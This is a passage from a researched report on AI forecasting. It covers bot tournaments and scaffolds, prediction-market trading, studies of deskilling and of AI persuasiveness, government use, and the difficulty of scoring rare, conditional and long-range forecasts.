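For the first four seasons, the choice of language model mattered most. Metaculus enters dozens of bots that use the same prompt of about 30 lines with different models. Each bot searches the news, makes five forecasts and combines them. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way. One of these simple bots, using OpenAI's o1 model, came first in early 2025, and another, using o3, came second of 96 the following quarter. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version scored better for all eight.

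Bots also need search. Metaculus cites a live test of the AIA Forecaster in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. The choice of search company seems to matter little. Using more than one source may help, since prize-winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament averaged 1.75 sources and the others 1.00. The superforecaster who works with Preseen says its system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board for one Cup question. Few human entrants would have had the time or language skills to do the same.

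Most successful developers also repeat the forecast and combine the results, and many then recalibrate them. A recalibration program compares a bot's past forecasts with what happened and adjusts its new ones. For example, if events that the bot gave an 80% chance happened only 70% of the time, the program lowers its next 80% forecast. Metaculus found that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in October 2025 that the best models were improving by the same amount each year on ForecastBench, although the questions were different.

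Developers call the program that manages these steps a scaffold. According to Metaculus, the scaffold that won the tournament in the second quarter of 2025 produced one report from base rates and another from the details of the case, then collected five forecasts from three models. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than Metaculus' simple bot using GPT-5. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves scores about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

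The nine-month estimate is the middle of a wide range, since gaining 5 to 11 points would take about 6 to 12 months. It is probably too high for a typical scaffold, because some of the top five bots in a large field will have been lucky. The simple bots did fall behind later, and the best of them came 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. But better scaffolds may not be the only reason, because developers could switch to newer models during the spring season. Nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered Metaculus' survey had used GPT-5.4, while the best of Metaculus' own bots ran on GPT-5.1.

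The surveys of developers are weaker evidence than these direct comparisons. Metaculus received 39 replies about the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of them from prize winners. The winners typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. This doesn't prove that extra calls improve forecasts, because developers who pay for more calls may also be more careful in other ways. The spring 2026 survey drew 58 replies. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no statistically significant relationship between any of them and accuracy.

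Simple mistakes can outweigh the benefits of a forecasting bot's clever design. One developer lost 80 points on one question because his bot confused the units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. These errors are weak evidence of how well the bot could judge events, but both would have harmed an organisation that relied on it.

Even so, building a competitive system is no longer expensive. Seven of the ten best bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, and in the autumn survey, the hours developers spent on a bot had almost no correlation with its score. People who want AI help with forecasting can probably get most of the available accuracy without paying for a specialist product, but they can't get it from a model alone. In May 2026, the best model with a fixed prompt was still about 16 points behind the pros on Metaculus' leaderboard. On a straight-line projection, such models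 would catch up around June 2027.

### Trading profits

Prediction markets offer another live test, because a forecaster whose estimates are more accurate than the market price can profit. Preseen claims that Theo Summer, one of its founders, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

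Summer's return may have been luck. If market prices were exactly right, no betting strategy would make money on average, and the chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times would be at most 1 in 55,000. Millions of people use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so a few reckless gamblers could do it by luck. Far fewer people build AI forecasters, so luck is a less likely explanation for Summer's return. But developers who lose their stakes have no reason to tell journalists, so nobody knows how many have tried.

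If the profit does reflect skill, forecasting may be only part of it. A trader can profit by finding the questions where the market price is wrong, without having to beat it on every question. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find one such market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can search hundreds of markets a week. This may explain how one developer made so much money even though Dominus found no forecaster on ForecastBench that reliably beat the market price across all the questions. Summer doubts he could repeat the feat, since his system has already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems now compete for the rest.

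The reports also leave unclear how much Summer decided for himself. If the system chose the bets and their sizes, his profit is evidence about AI on its own. If he chose them after reading its forecasts, the profit would be a rare success for AI assistance, though it comes from one trader with no comparison group.

FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the summer Cup, bets on Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price. Its portfolio grew by 6% from an initial $100,000 between June and early September 2026, but a gain of that size over three months could easily be chance. The company also told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from a business that sells forecasts and could have chosen not to report a loss.

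Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Prices might then become more accurate, and anyone who read them would benefit without consulting an AI directly. But if most traders used the same few models, the market would no longer provide an independent check on those models' forecasts.

### Forecasts of politics and war

Most questions in tournaments and markets concern events that many people can forecast from public information, but political scientists might have an advantage on questions about the health of a democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys such experts about American democracy, has presented their forecasts alongside those of the Metaculus community and of AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The group's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also includes the AI systems' explanations,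 so readers can see why the systems disagree.

The comparison can't yet show who is more accurate, because it includes no scores. The forecasts were made on different dates. Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, FutureSearch's between 7 and 27 July, and the experts had until 27 July. The Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Later forecasters could use news that Mantic's system didn't have, so a simple comparison of scores would favour them. The experts also answered questions about only six of the events.

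Bright Line Watch reports both the experts' median forecast for each of the six events and a version adjusted for pessimism. Once the events resolve, it could score both versions to test whether correcting the experts' bias with a formula makes their forecasts more accurate, though with only six events, even a large difference would be weak evidence.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied how language models reason about a war that began in 2026, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. They chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before Israeli and American strikes on Iran, and 6 March, and gave the models only the news available at each one. They then asked 42 questions that later events could settle and five broader ones about where the war was heading.

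The models' forecasts often focused on military costs, deterrence and supplies rather than political rhetoric, and some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones, where several governments were sending ambiguous signals and Iran's leadership was changing. At first they tended to predict rapid containment, but as more news arrived, they increasingly described a long war of attrition becoming entrenched across the region.

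Li and colleagues say they did not design the study as a forecasting benchmark. The war was still going on when they published it in March 2026, and they treat some answers as "not yet" rather than a definite no. They also chose the 11 moments after the events, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which ones they remembered most vividly. A model asked about escalation on 27 February therefore had help that no analyst had that day, because someone who knew what followed had picked the moment and the subject. The study is better evidence that models can reason sensibly about a crisis when pointed to it than that they would have raised the alarm themselves.

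## How forecasters and institutions use AI, and what happens to human skill

The AI systems that now win forecasting tournaments still depend on people, but the people who build them no longer forecast each question. They choose a bot's sources, write its instructions and look for its mistakes, and tournament rules forbid them to change its answers. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize winners from Metaculus' autumn 2025 and spring 2026 bot tournaments for up to an hour each. The builders explained how their bots had handled a recent question, what had gone wrong and how they tested changes. All 15 were men, most worked in software, and nine had experience of forecasting themselves. Wilson works at Metaculus and recruited the participants. The study included no unsuccessful builders for comparison, so it is better evidence of what the work is like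 than of what makes a bot accurate.

### Building and checking a bot

One bot builder who finished in the top five described a question about how many cities a website would list. His bot took an image of the page, counted 29 dots and found that the text dated from 2022. It then found on LinkedIn that the page's author had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped, and it gave a 90% probability that the number would stay at 29. A careful person could do this for one question but could hardly do it for a few hundred. The builder contributed by encouraging this kind of digging, and he later added the episode to the bot's instructions as an example.

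Bots still can't reach some data that people can get easily. Some figures appear only in interactive dashboards after a visitor clicks through several filters, and some websites restrict automated access. One bot developer gave the example of plywood prices at the retailer Home Depot, which people can look up but bots struggle to get. Dhawka and colleagues expect that the very best forecasts will require people to find and read such sources. But Robert de Neufville, the superforecaster who works with the startup Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that developers should find it relatively easy to fix the problem of web pages that bots can't read.

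Many builders tried to give their bots the habits of good human forecasters, often without success. One bot made 54 forecasts per question by working through high, middle and low scenarios and then variants of each. Another weighted eight forecasts by the models' reported confidence. Both were among the less competitive bots in the group, while a builder in the top 15 used a single model and no averaging. "Every time I try and do something fancy, it's worse," said the builder whose bot had counted the dots. These results suggest that elaborate forms of averaging add little, but there are too few bots here to overturn the evidence that averaging usually helps.

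Testing was harder still, and only two builders described backtesting. One of them paid about $1 per question, so 100 questions cost about $100, a lot for someone who could win a few thousand dollars at best. He still found the results very noisy. Most builders judged their bots by reading the reasoning behind the forecasts, and one pair spent about half their development time doing this. Once their bots were running, builders read much less, from ten minutes a day to a couple of hours a month, and often looked only at forecasts that seemed odd. One said that when he sees an odd forecast, he asks himself whether his bot is being very smart or very dumb.

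A builder who works this way uses his own judgment of events mainly when his bot disagrees with other forecasters, so he is unlikely to notice a mistake that both make. Some faults also don't produce odd forecasts. In one bot, a bug sometimes garbled the instructions, and the models kept giving answers that were probably worse but looked normal. Another builder pointed out that the human crowd is becoming a poorer check because some of its forecasts now come from AI.

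De Neufville has changed his mind about how much human judgment matters. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He thinks forecasters often rely on judgment as a shortcut because they lack time for a proper analysis, and that models don't have to. He still sees models misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning and miss connections, but he notes that people do too. He thinks it is still unclear how much human supervision AI forecasters need.

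Companies on both sides of the debate over whether AI will surpass human forecasters have a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says that his company's superforecaster knows AI will surpass him. Good Judgment's business relies on its teams of human superforecasters. The latest Metaculus comparison between professionals and bots was too close to resolve the question.

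### What happens to skill when people use AI

People who supervise an AI forecaster need to recognise its wrong answers, which may take skills they no longer practise. A search of one large preprint archive found no study of forecasters who had lost access to AI. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work and is mixed.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure called the skilling effect, which is the quality of people's unaided decisions after a period of AI help, minus the quality they would have reached by then without that help. A negative value means deskilling. Researchers need a control group, rather than just a comparison with people's own past decisions, because a novice who improves a little while using AI might have improved more without it.

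In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

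Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, average scores ranged from 65 to 86%. In the three where people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, they ranged from 24 to 39%. But people chose their own approach, and each average comes from only a handful of people, since there were 26 users across the six groups. The experiment also measured whether people learned something new within an hour, not whether experts forget what they already know.

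*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar drawback to AI help on fraction problems. In an experiment with 585 people, those who started with AI help solved more problems than the control group while they had it, but fewer after it was removed. People's results with AI can therefore be a poor guide to what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so AI didn't necessarily cause the whole difference.

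A study of doctors offers evidence on whether using AI weakens skills people already have. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without the AI. They found them in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

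This study had no control group, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other researchers' published objections to it. The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

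A Norwegian trial came closer to the right design because it introduced AI and then withdrew it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
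|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, such as age, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group of doctors. Before the adjustment, the less experienced doctors seemed to have kept about half of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older, and older patients have more polyps. The trial is too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

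Judging whether news is true is closer to forecasting than any of these tasks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports on 67 people who discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. They began each session by judging items alone, and their accuracy on these was 6.8 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The decline could be due to chance, but any improvement was probably small.

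### Why forecasting may be different

A developer whose code fails usually finds out within seconds, and Shen and Tamkin think their control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. A forecaster working on an ordinary question waits weeks or months for the outcome, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether her probability was sensible. If she learns little from forecasting alone, she may also lose little by handing the work to an AI. Past participation in the Good Judgment Project showed no significant benefit, which supports this.

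Slow and noisy feedback would also make a loss of skill hard to detect. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers every question with either 80% or 20%. Her Brier score would average 0.16 but vary widely from question to question. If she came to rely on AI and her unaided average worsened to 0.18, the loss would be about as large as the gain from the Project's training in its best year. For that difference to be twice its standard error, she would need about 1,150 unaided forecasts from before the change and as many from after it, which would take more than two decades at 100 questions a year. Researchers could detect the loss much sooner by giving the same questions to people with and without a history of AI use, because much of the luck would then affect both groups' scores alike.

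The result on finding errors in code is the most likely to matter for forecasting. Bot builders do something similar when they decide whether their bot's output is smart or dumb, and several of those Dhawka and colleagues interviewed drew on their own forecasting experience to do it. Someone who has only read AI forecasts may find this harder, but that is an inference from programming, and nobody has tested it on forecasters.

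AI could also make people better forecasters. Most people who forecast alone have no one to suggest a comparison class or criticise a draft, but a language model can do both. It can also set practice questions about obscure past events and reveal the answers immediately, so a learner could get years' worth of feedback in an afternoon.

Some evidence from education is encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,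 Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later did better when performing colonoscopies themselves, although the study included only six doctors.

Access to a good AI coach doesn't guarantee improvement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 43 elite debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around an AI that had been more persuasive than they were. The tool showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written instead. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. They had better feedback than forecasters normally get, though eight hours is little training compared with the almost nine years' experience they had on average.

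Developers can design assistants that hold back answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that earlier assistants of this kind prevented skill loss but hadn't yet left people better off than working without AI. People also have to want to practice. In Ming's forecasting pilot, most users copied the AI or only asked it to confirm a guess, neither of which gives them much practice.

### Explanations that persuade

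AI forecasts usually come with written reasons, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers to take the forecasts seriously. Good reasons let readers check a forecast, but a fluent explanation can also persuade them when the forecast is wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

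The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also had trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt the other side had made things up.

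The people in these conversations weren't forecasting, and a forecaster who expects to be scored may read more critically than someone giving an opinion on policy. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used a task closer to forecasting, in which people rated the plausibility of different answers to common-sense questions. AI-written arguments in favour of an answer raised its rating when the answer was implausible, but lowered it when the answer was correct and highly plausible.

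If forecasters react in the same way, written reasons will tend to pull their probabilities towards the middle. This would do the most harm in forecasts of rare events. An analyst who gives a coup a 3% chance might say 12% after reading a page of sensible reasons why it could happen. If her ministry evacuates staff when the estimated risk reaches 10%, it would now evacuate them, even though the page contained no new evidence.

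When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But by then, someone may already have acted on the changed opinion. A forecaster can partly protect herself by writing down her own probability before she reads the AI's reasons. This also preserves an independent forecast that can be combined with the AI's.

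### Forecasts in government and business

AI forecasting companies say they already have institutional customers, but they have published little that outsiders can check. According to The Straits Times, Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. The article doesn't say what the government wanted to know, how accurate the forecasts were or whether any official acted on them. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says that customers use its forecasts when they trade, and that this probably already has a small effect on markets.

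Governments had access to well-tested crowd forecasts long before language models could produce forecasts. Besides IARPA's tournament and the American intelligence analysts' prediction market, the RAND Forecasting Initiative puts policy questions to a crowd of forecasters, and in 2020 the British government launched an internal forecasting site called Cosmic Bazaar. Accuracy scores, including those of IARPA's crowds, can't show whether a minister or general chose differently because of a forecast. To show that, an institution would need a record of what officials planned beforehand, what the forecast was and what they did next. There is no well-documented case of an AI forecast changing a decision.

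Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says that hedge funds are usually his quickest buyers because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. A trader who gets a better probability in the morning can bet on it the same day, and she can soon tell from her profits whether it was worth paying for. An official rarely has either advantage, because she may need several departments to agree before she can act, and if she helps prevent a crisis, nobody can be sure it would otherwise have happened.

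Officials may also prefer not to have clear forecasts. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) draws on her time in the British government to describe ministers who arrive with confident views that nobody has the standing or incentive to correct. She also describes policymakers who choose distant or diluted goals so that no measurable result can later reflect badly on them. A forecasting question with a deadline and resolution rules creates the kind of record these policymakers want to avoid.

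Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed supervision of lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results, without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry expected £10.4 billion in economic benefits but ended the contracts early, which cost a further £467 million.

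Gilbert thinks that anyone working in the field could have predicted the failure. She chose the example knowing how it ended, so it can't show how often such warnings are right. Still, the ministry heard objections and went ahead, and it might have responded the same way to a probability from an AI system. The choice of question also matters. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, so a correct forecast of the share alone could have falsely reassured ministers.

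Even a willing official may not know what to do with a single probability. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so, for each course of action they are considering. Asking a team of people all these questions is often too slow and expensive. He expects AI to make detailed forecasting affordable, which may be more useful to governments than a slightly better Brier score. It would also produce many forecasts that nobody can score, because they concern policies the government didn't choose.

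Governments can also think about the future without stating odds. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports on scenarios from the Government Office for Science that officials can use to check whether a policy would still work in several different futures. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of such exercises comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. He adds that Tetlock and his colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Officials who only ask an AI for a forecast don't get these benefits.

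AI may be influencing what British officials expect even if they never ask it for a probability. Drawing on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that language models now draft officials' emails and summarise ministers' briefings. A summary that leaves out one risk and stresses another can change what a minister expects to happen, but it contains no explicit forecast that anyone could score.

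### Unequal access

Veselovsky worries that ordinary investors without expensive AI tools will soon be unable to profit on prediction markets, and that Russia or China may have better systems. He sells such tools, so he has an interest in making them sound indispensable. Hobbyists' success in tournaments suggests that accurate forecasting is fairly cheap. One interviewed bot builder pays about $1 per forecast. At that price, a ministry could ask 1,000 questions a week for about $52,000 a year, which even a poor country could afford.

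Access to data is likely to be more unequal. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its AI specialised, paywalled datasets that standard models can't easily read. Intelligence agencies have classified material, and banks have records of their customers' payments. If these sources improve forecasts, the organisations that hold them will gain an advantage that a hobbyist can't match, though there is no public measurement of its size.

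Who controls the underlying models could also matter. Dunn points out that the British government depends on models built in the United States and China. A British official who wants to anticipate American tariffs or Chinese export controls may therefore be consulting a product of the country she is trying to predict. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that companies could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models argue for. A company could influence forecasts in a similar way, and a small bias would be hard to find because detecting it requires many resolved questions.

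If access were equal and the defence ministries of rival countries all used the same few models, each could query them to see what forecasts the others' analysts were probably getting. A government planning a surprise attack could then look for the option the models rate least likely.

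## Questions that tournaments score badly or not at all

Almost all the evidence on AI forecasting comes from questions that someone else wrote and that resolved within weeks or months. Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that those skew towards the shortest deadlines. Governments also need forecasts of events that are rare, decades away or dependent on their own actions, and tournament scores are weak evidence of how well anyone forecasts these.

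### Rare disasters

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $10 billion and preventing it costs $50 million, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, so her forecast leads to the wrong decision. Yet her Brier score is on average only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, worse than that of someone who says 1%. The best models' scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 200 times that much each year.

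The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, penalizes her more, by about 0.014 on average. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, recommend this rule for catastrophes because it punishes forecasters who dismiss one that then happens. In 1997 they asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 5% and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, by a larger margin under the logarithmic rule than under Brier's.

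A harsher scoring rule gives forecasters better incentives, but it can't make up for missing evidence. After 100 independent questions without a disaster, the data favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.999¹⁰⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰). The difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio. Even if the true chance is 1% on each question, there is a 37% chance that all 100 will pass without a disaster and the forecaster who said 0.1% will score better. A single disaster among the 100 would shift the ratio to about 4 to 1 in favour of 1%.

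Some disasters, such as epidemics and hyperinflations, begin with accelerating growth that later breaks. For these, a yes/no question can hide large errors about how bad things will get. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models forecast a range of outcomes, including a high value with an estimated 10% chance of being exceeded. They scored the whole range with a rule that in effect adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold.

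One test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). More capable models also did worse on COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and hyperinflations. They recognised that growth was accelerating but projected it too far. The reversal did not appear when Merrill and colleagues scored the measles forecasts at a single threshold.

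These tests don't closely resemble how an agency would use AI. The models mostly received unlabelled numbers and used minimal reasoning settings. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of the COVID-19 data, more capable models did better again, though naming the hyperinflations made no difference. The models also erred by overestimating the danger. In measles, their high estimates came closer to the actual peaks in severe seasons but overshot in the more common mild ones. A hospital planning for the worst case might prefer forecasts that err this way.

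### Conditional and causal forecasts

An official choosing a policy needs to know what will happen under each option. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. This doesn't isolate a policy's effect, because whatever makes the policy likely to pass may also affect the outcome. Conditional forecasts therefore can't on their own make the relative value of different policies "unmistakably clear", as Gaia Dempsey said they would in an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*.

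Suppose a parliament is considering a bread subsidy, and a poor harvest would make both the subsidy and food riots more likely.

| | Poor harvest | Good harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this harvest | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the subsidy passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of riots with the subsidy | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of riots without it | 50% | 10% |

Suppose a subsidy makes riots less likely after both good and poor harvests, but parliament passes it mostly after poor ones, when riots are more likely. The chance of riots is then 34% if the subsidy passes and 15% if it doesn't. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a shopkeeper who hears only that the subsidy has passed should put the chance of riots at 34%. But a minister who mistook the difference between the forecasts for the subsidy's effect would vote against it. She needs the chance of riots if parliament's decision didn't depend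 on the harvest, which is 19% with the subsidy and 26% without it.

FutureSearch offers separate tools for conditional and causal questions. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users that if the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. But nearly identical forecasts can hide a real effect. If the subsidy cut the chance of riots after a poor harvest to 17%, both conditional forecasts would be about 15%, even though the subsidy would prevent two thirds of the riots that would otherwise follow poor harvests.

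FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* sets out four assumptions for its causal tool: one person makes the decision, she makes it soon, it is hard to undo, and the forecaster has the full context. Under these assumptions, her choice reveals little about the world that the forecaster didn't already know. A grant-maker might meet these conditions, but a parliament rarely would. FutureSearch says it has validated its forecaster, but it also sells the product.

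When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025, they did significantly worse on even ordinary conditional questions than on standard ones, and seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. A search found no published report of the test and no results from the new benchmark, so outsiders can't check how large the gap was or whether it has closed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that a superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds made models significantly less accurate, but its 100 questions came from ForecastBench and did not test conditional forecasting.

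### Replaying history in a game

To score a causal forecast directly, researchers would have to see what happened both with and without the policy. They can do this in a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers save a game at turn 60 and give forecasters a report on it. Then they copy the saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on and score the forecasts against the result. In two pilots they turned a civilization into a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

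One check suggests that the difficulty lies in judging effects rather than understanding the question. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the wording was conditional but nothing had changed. When the condition was an actual switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than if it had assigned 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations, and two interventions are too few for firm conclusions.

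If the game is continued only once after the change, the result also depends on luck. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the game many times from the same starting point and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. This would also help score forecasts of rare disasters, because 10,000 replays could easily distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

Skill at forecasting Freeciv games may not carry over to world politics. The computer players follow fixed rules, whereas governments adapt and can read forecasts about themselves. Across 30 models, scores on ordinary Freeciv questions correlated at only 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Lee and colleagues also had ten people forecast the game, and their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. A comparison with skilled human forecasters would need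 a much larger study.

Randomised experiments can settle causal questions about the real world. GPT-4 answered one such question in the Auckland study when it correctly predicted how anger would change people's ratings of a colleague. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) extends this kind of test to 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Questions from the same paper share a setting and often a result, so the test covers fewer than 1,459 independent cases. It also can't include the policies that matter most in a crisis, because nobody can assign wars or sanctions to countries at random.

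### Forecasts decades ahead

Language models are too new for anyone to have checked their forecasts over ten years. Old human forecasts are often hard to check too. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples from the 1970s and 1980s, including a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. That forecast is easy to compare with the actual figure, which was about 6.1 billion. Many others are too imprecise to check, and Open Philanthropy notes that the agency measuring a quantity may have stopped doing so by the forecast's deadline.

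Tetlock and colleagues ran a rare study with clear questions and a long wait for the answers. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. People worked quickly, at about one country a minute. The table shows average Brier scores. The baseline is a constant forecast equal to how often changes happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

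| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. The others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer reliable principles for predicting when a country will break up.

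The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the study counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups forecast them. Its statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, which makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues say they also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The study shows that some people could foresee some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had doubted, but it doesn't show that long-range forecasts are generally reliable.

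One proposal for testing AI over such periods is to train a model only on text from before some date, such as 1930, and ask it about the decades that followed. The test would give results at once, and the model shouldn't know the outcomes. But far less text survives from earlier periods, so the model would probably be weaker than current ones, and its failures would prove little about them. Modern introductions and corrected dates in digitised books could also reveal what happened. Researchers would have to choose questions that people at the time might have asked, despite knowing which ones turned out to matter. Even a thousand questions about 1930 to 1960 would cover only one Depression and one world war.

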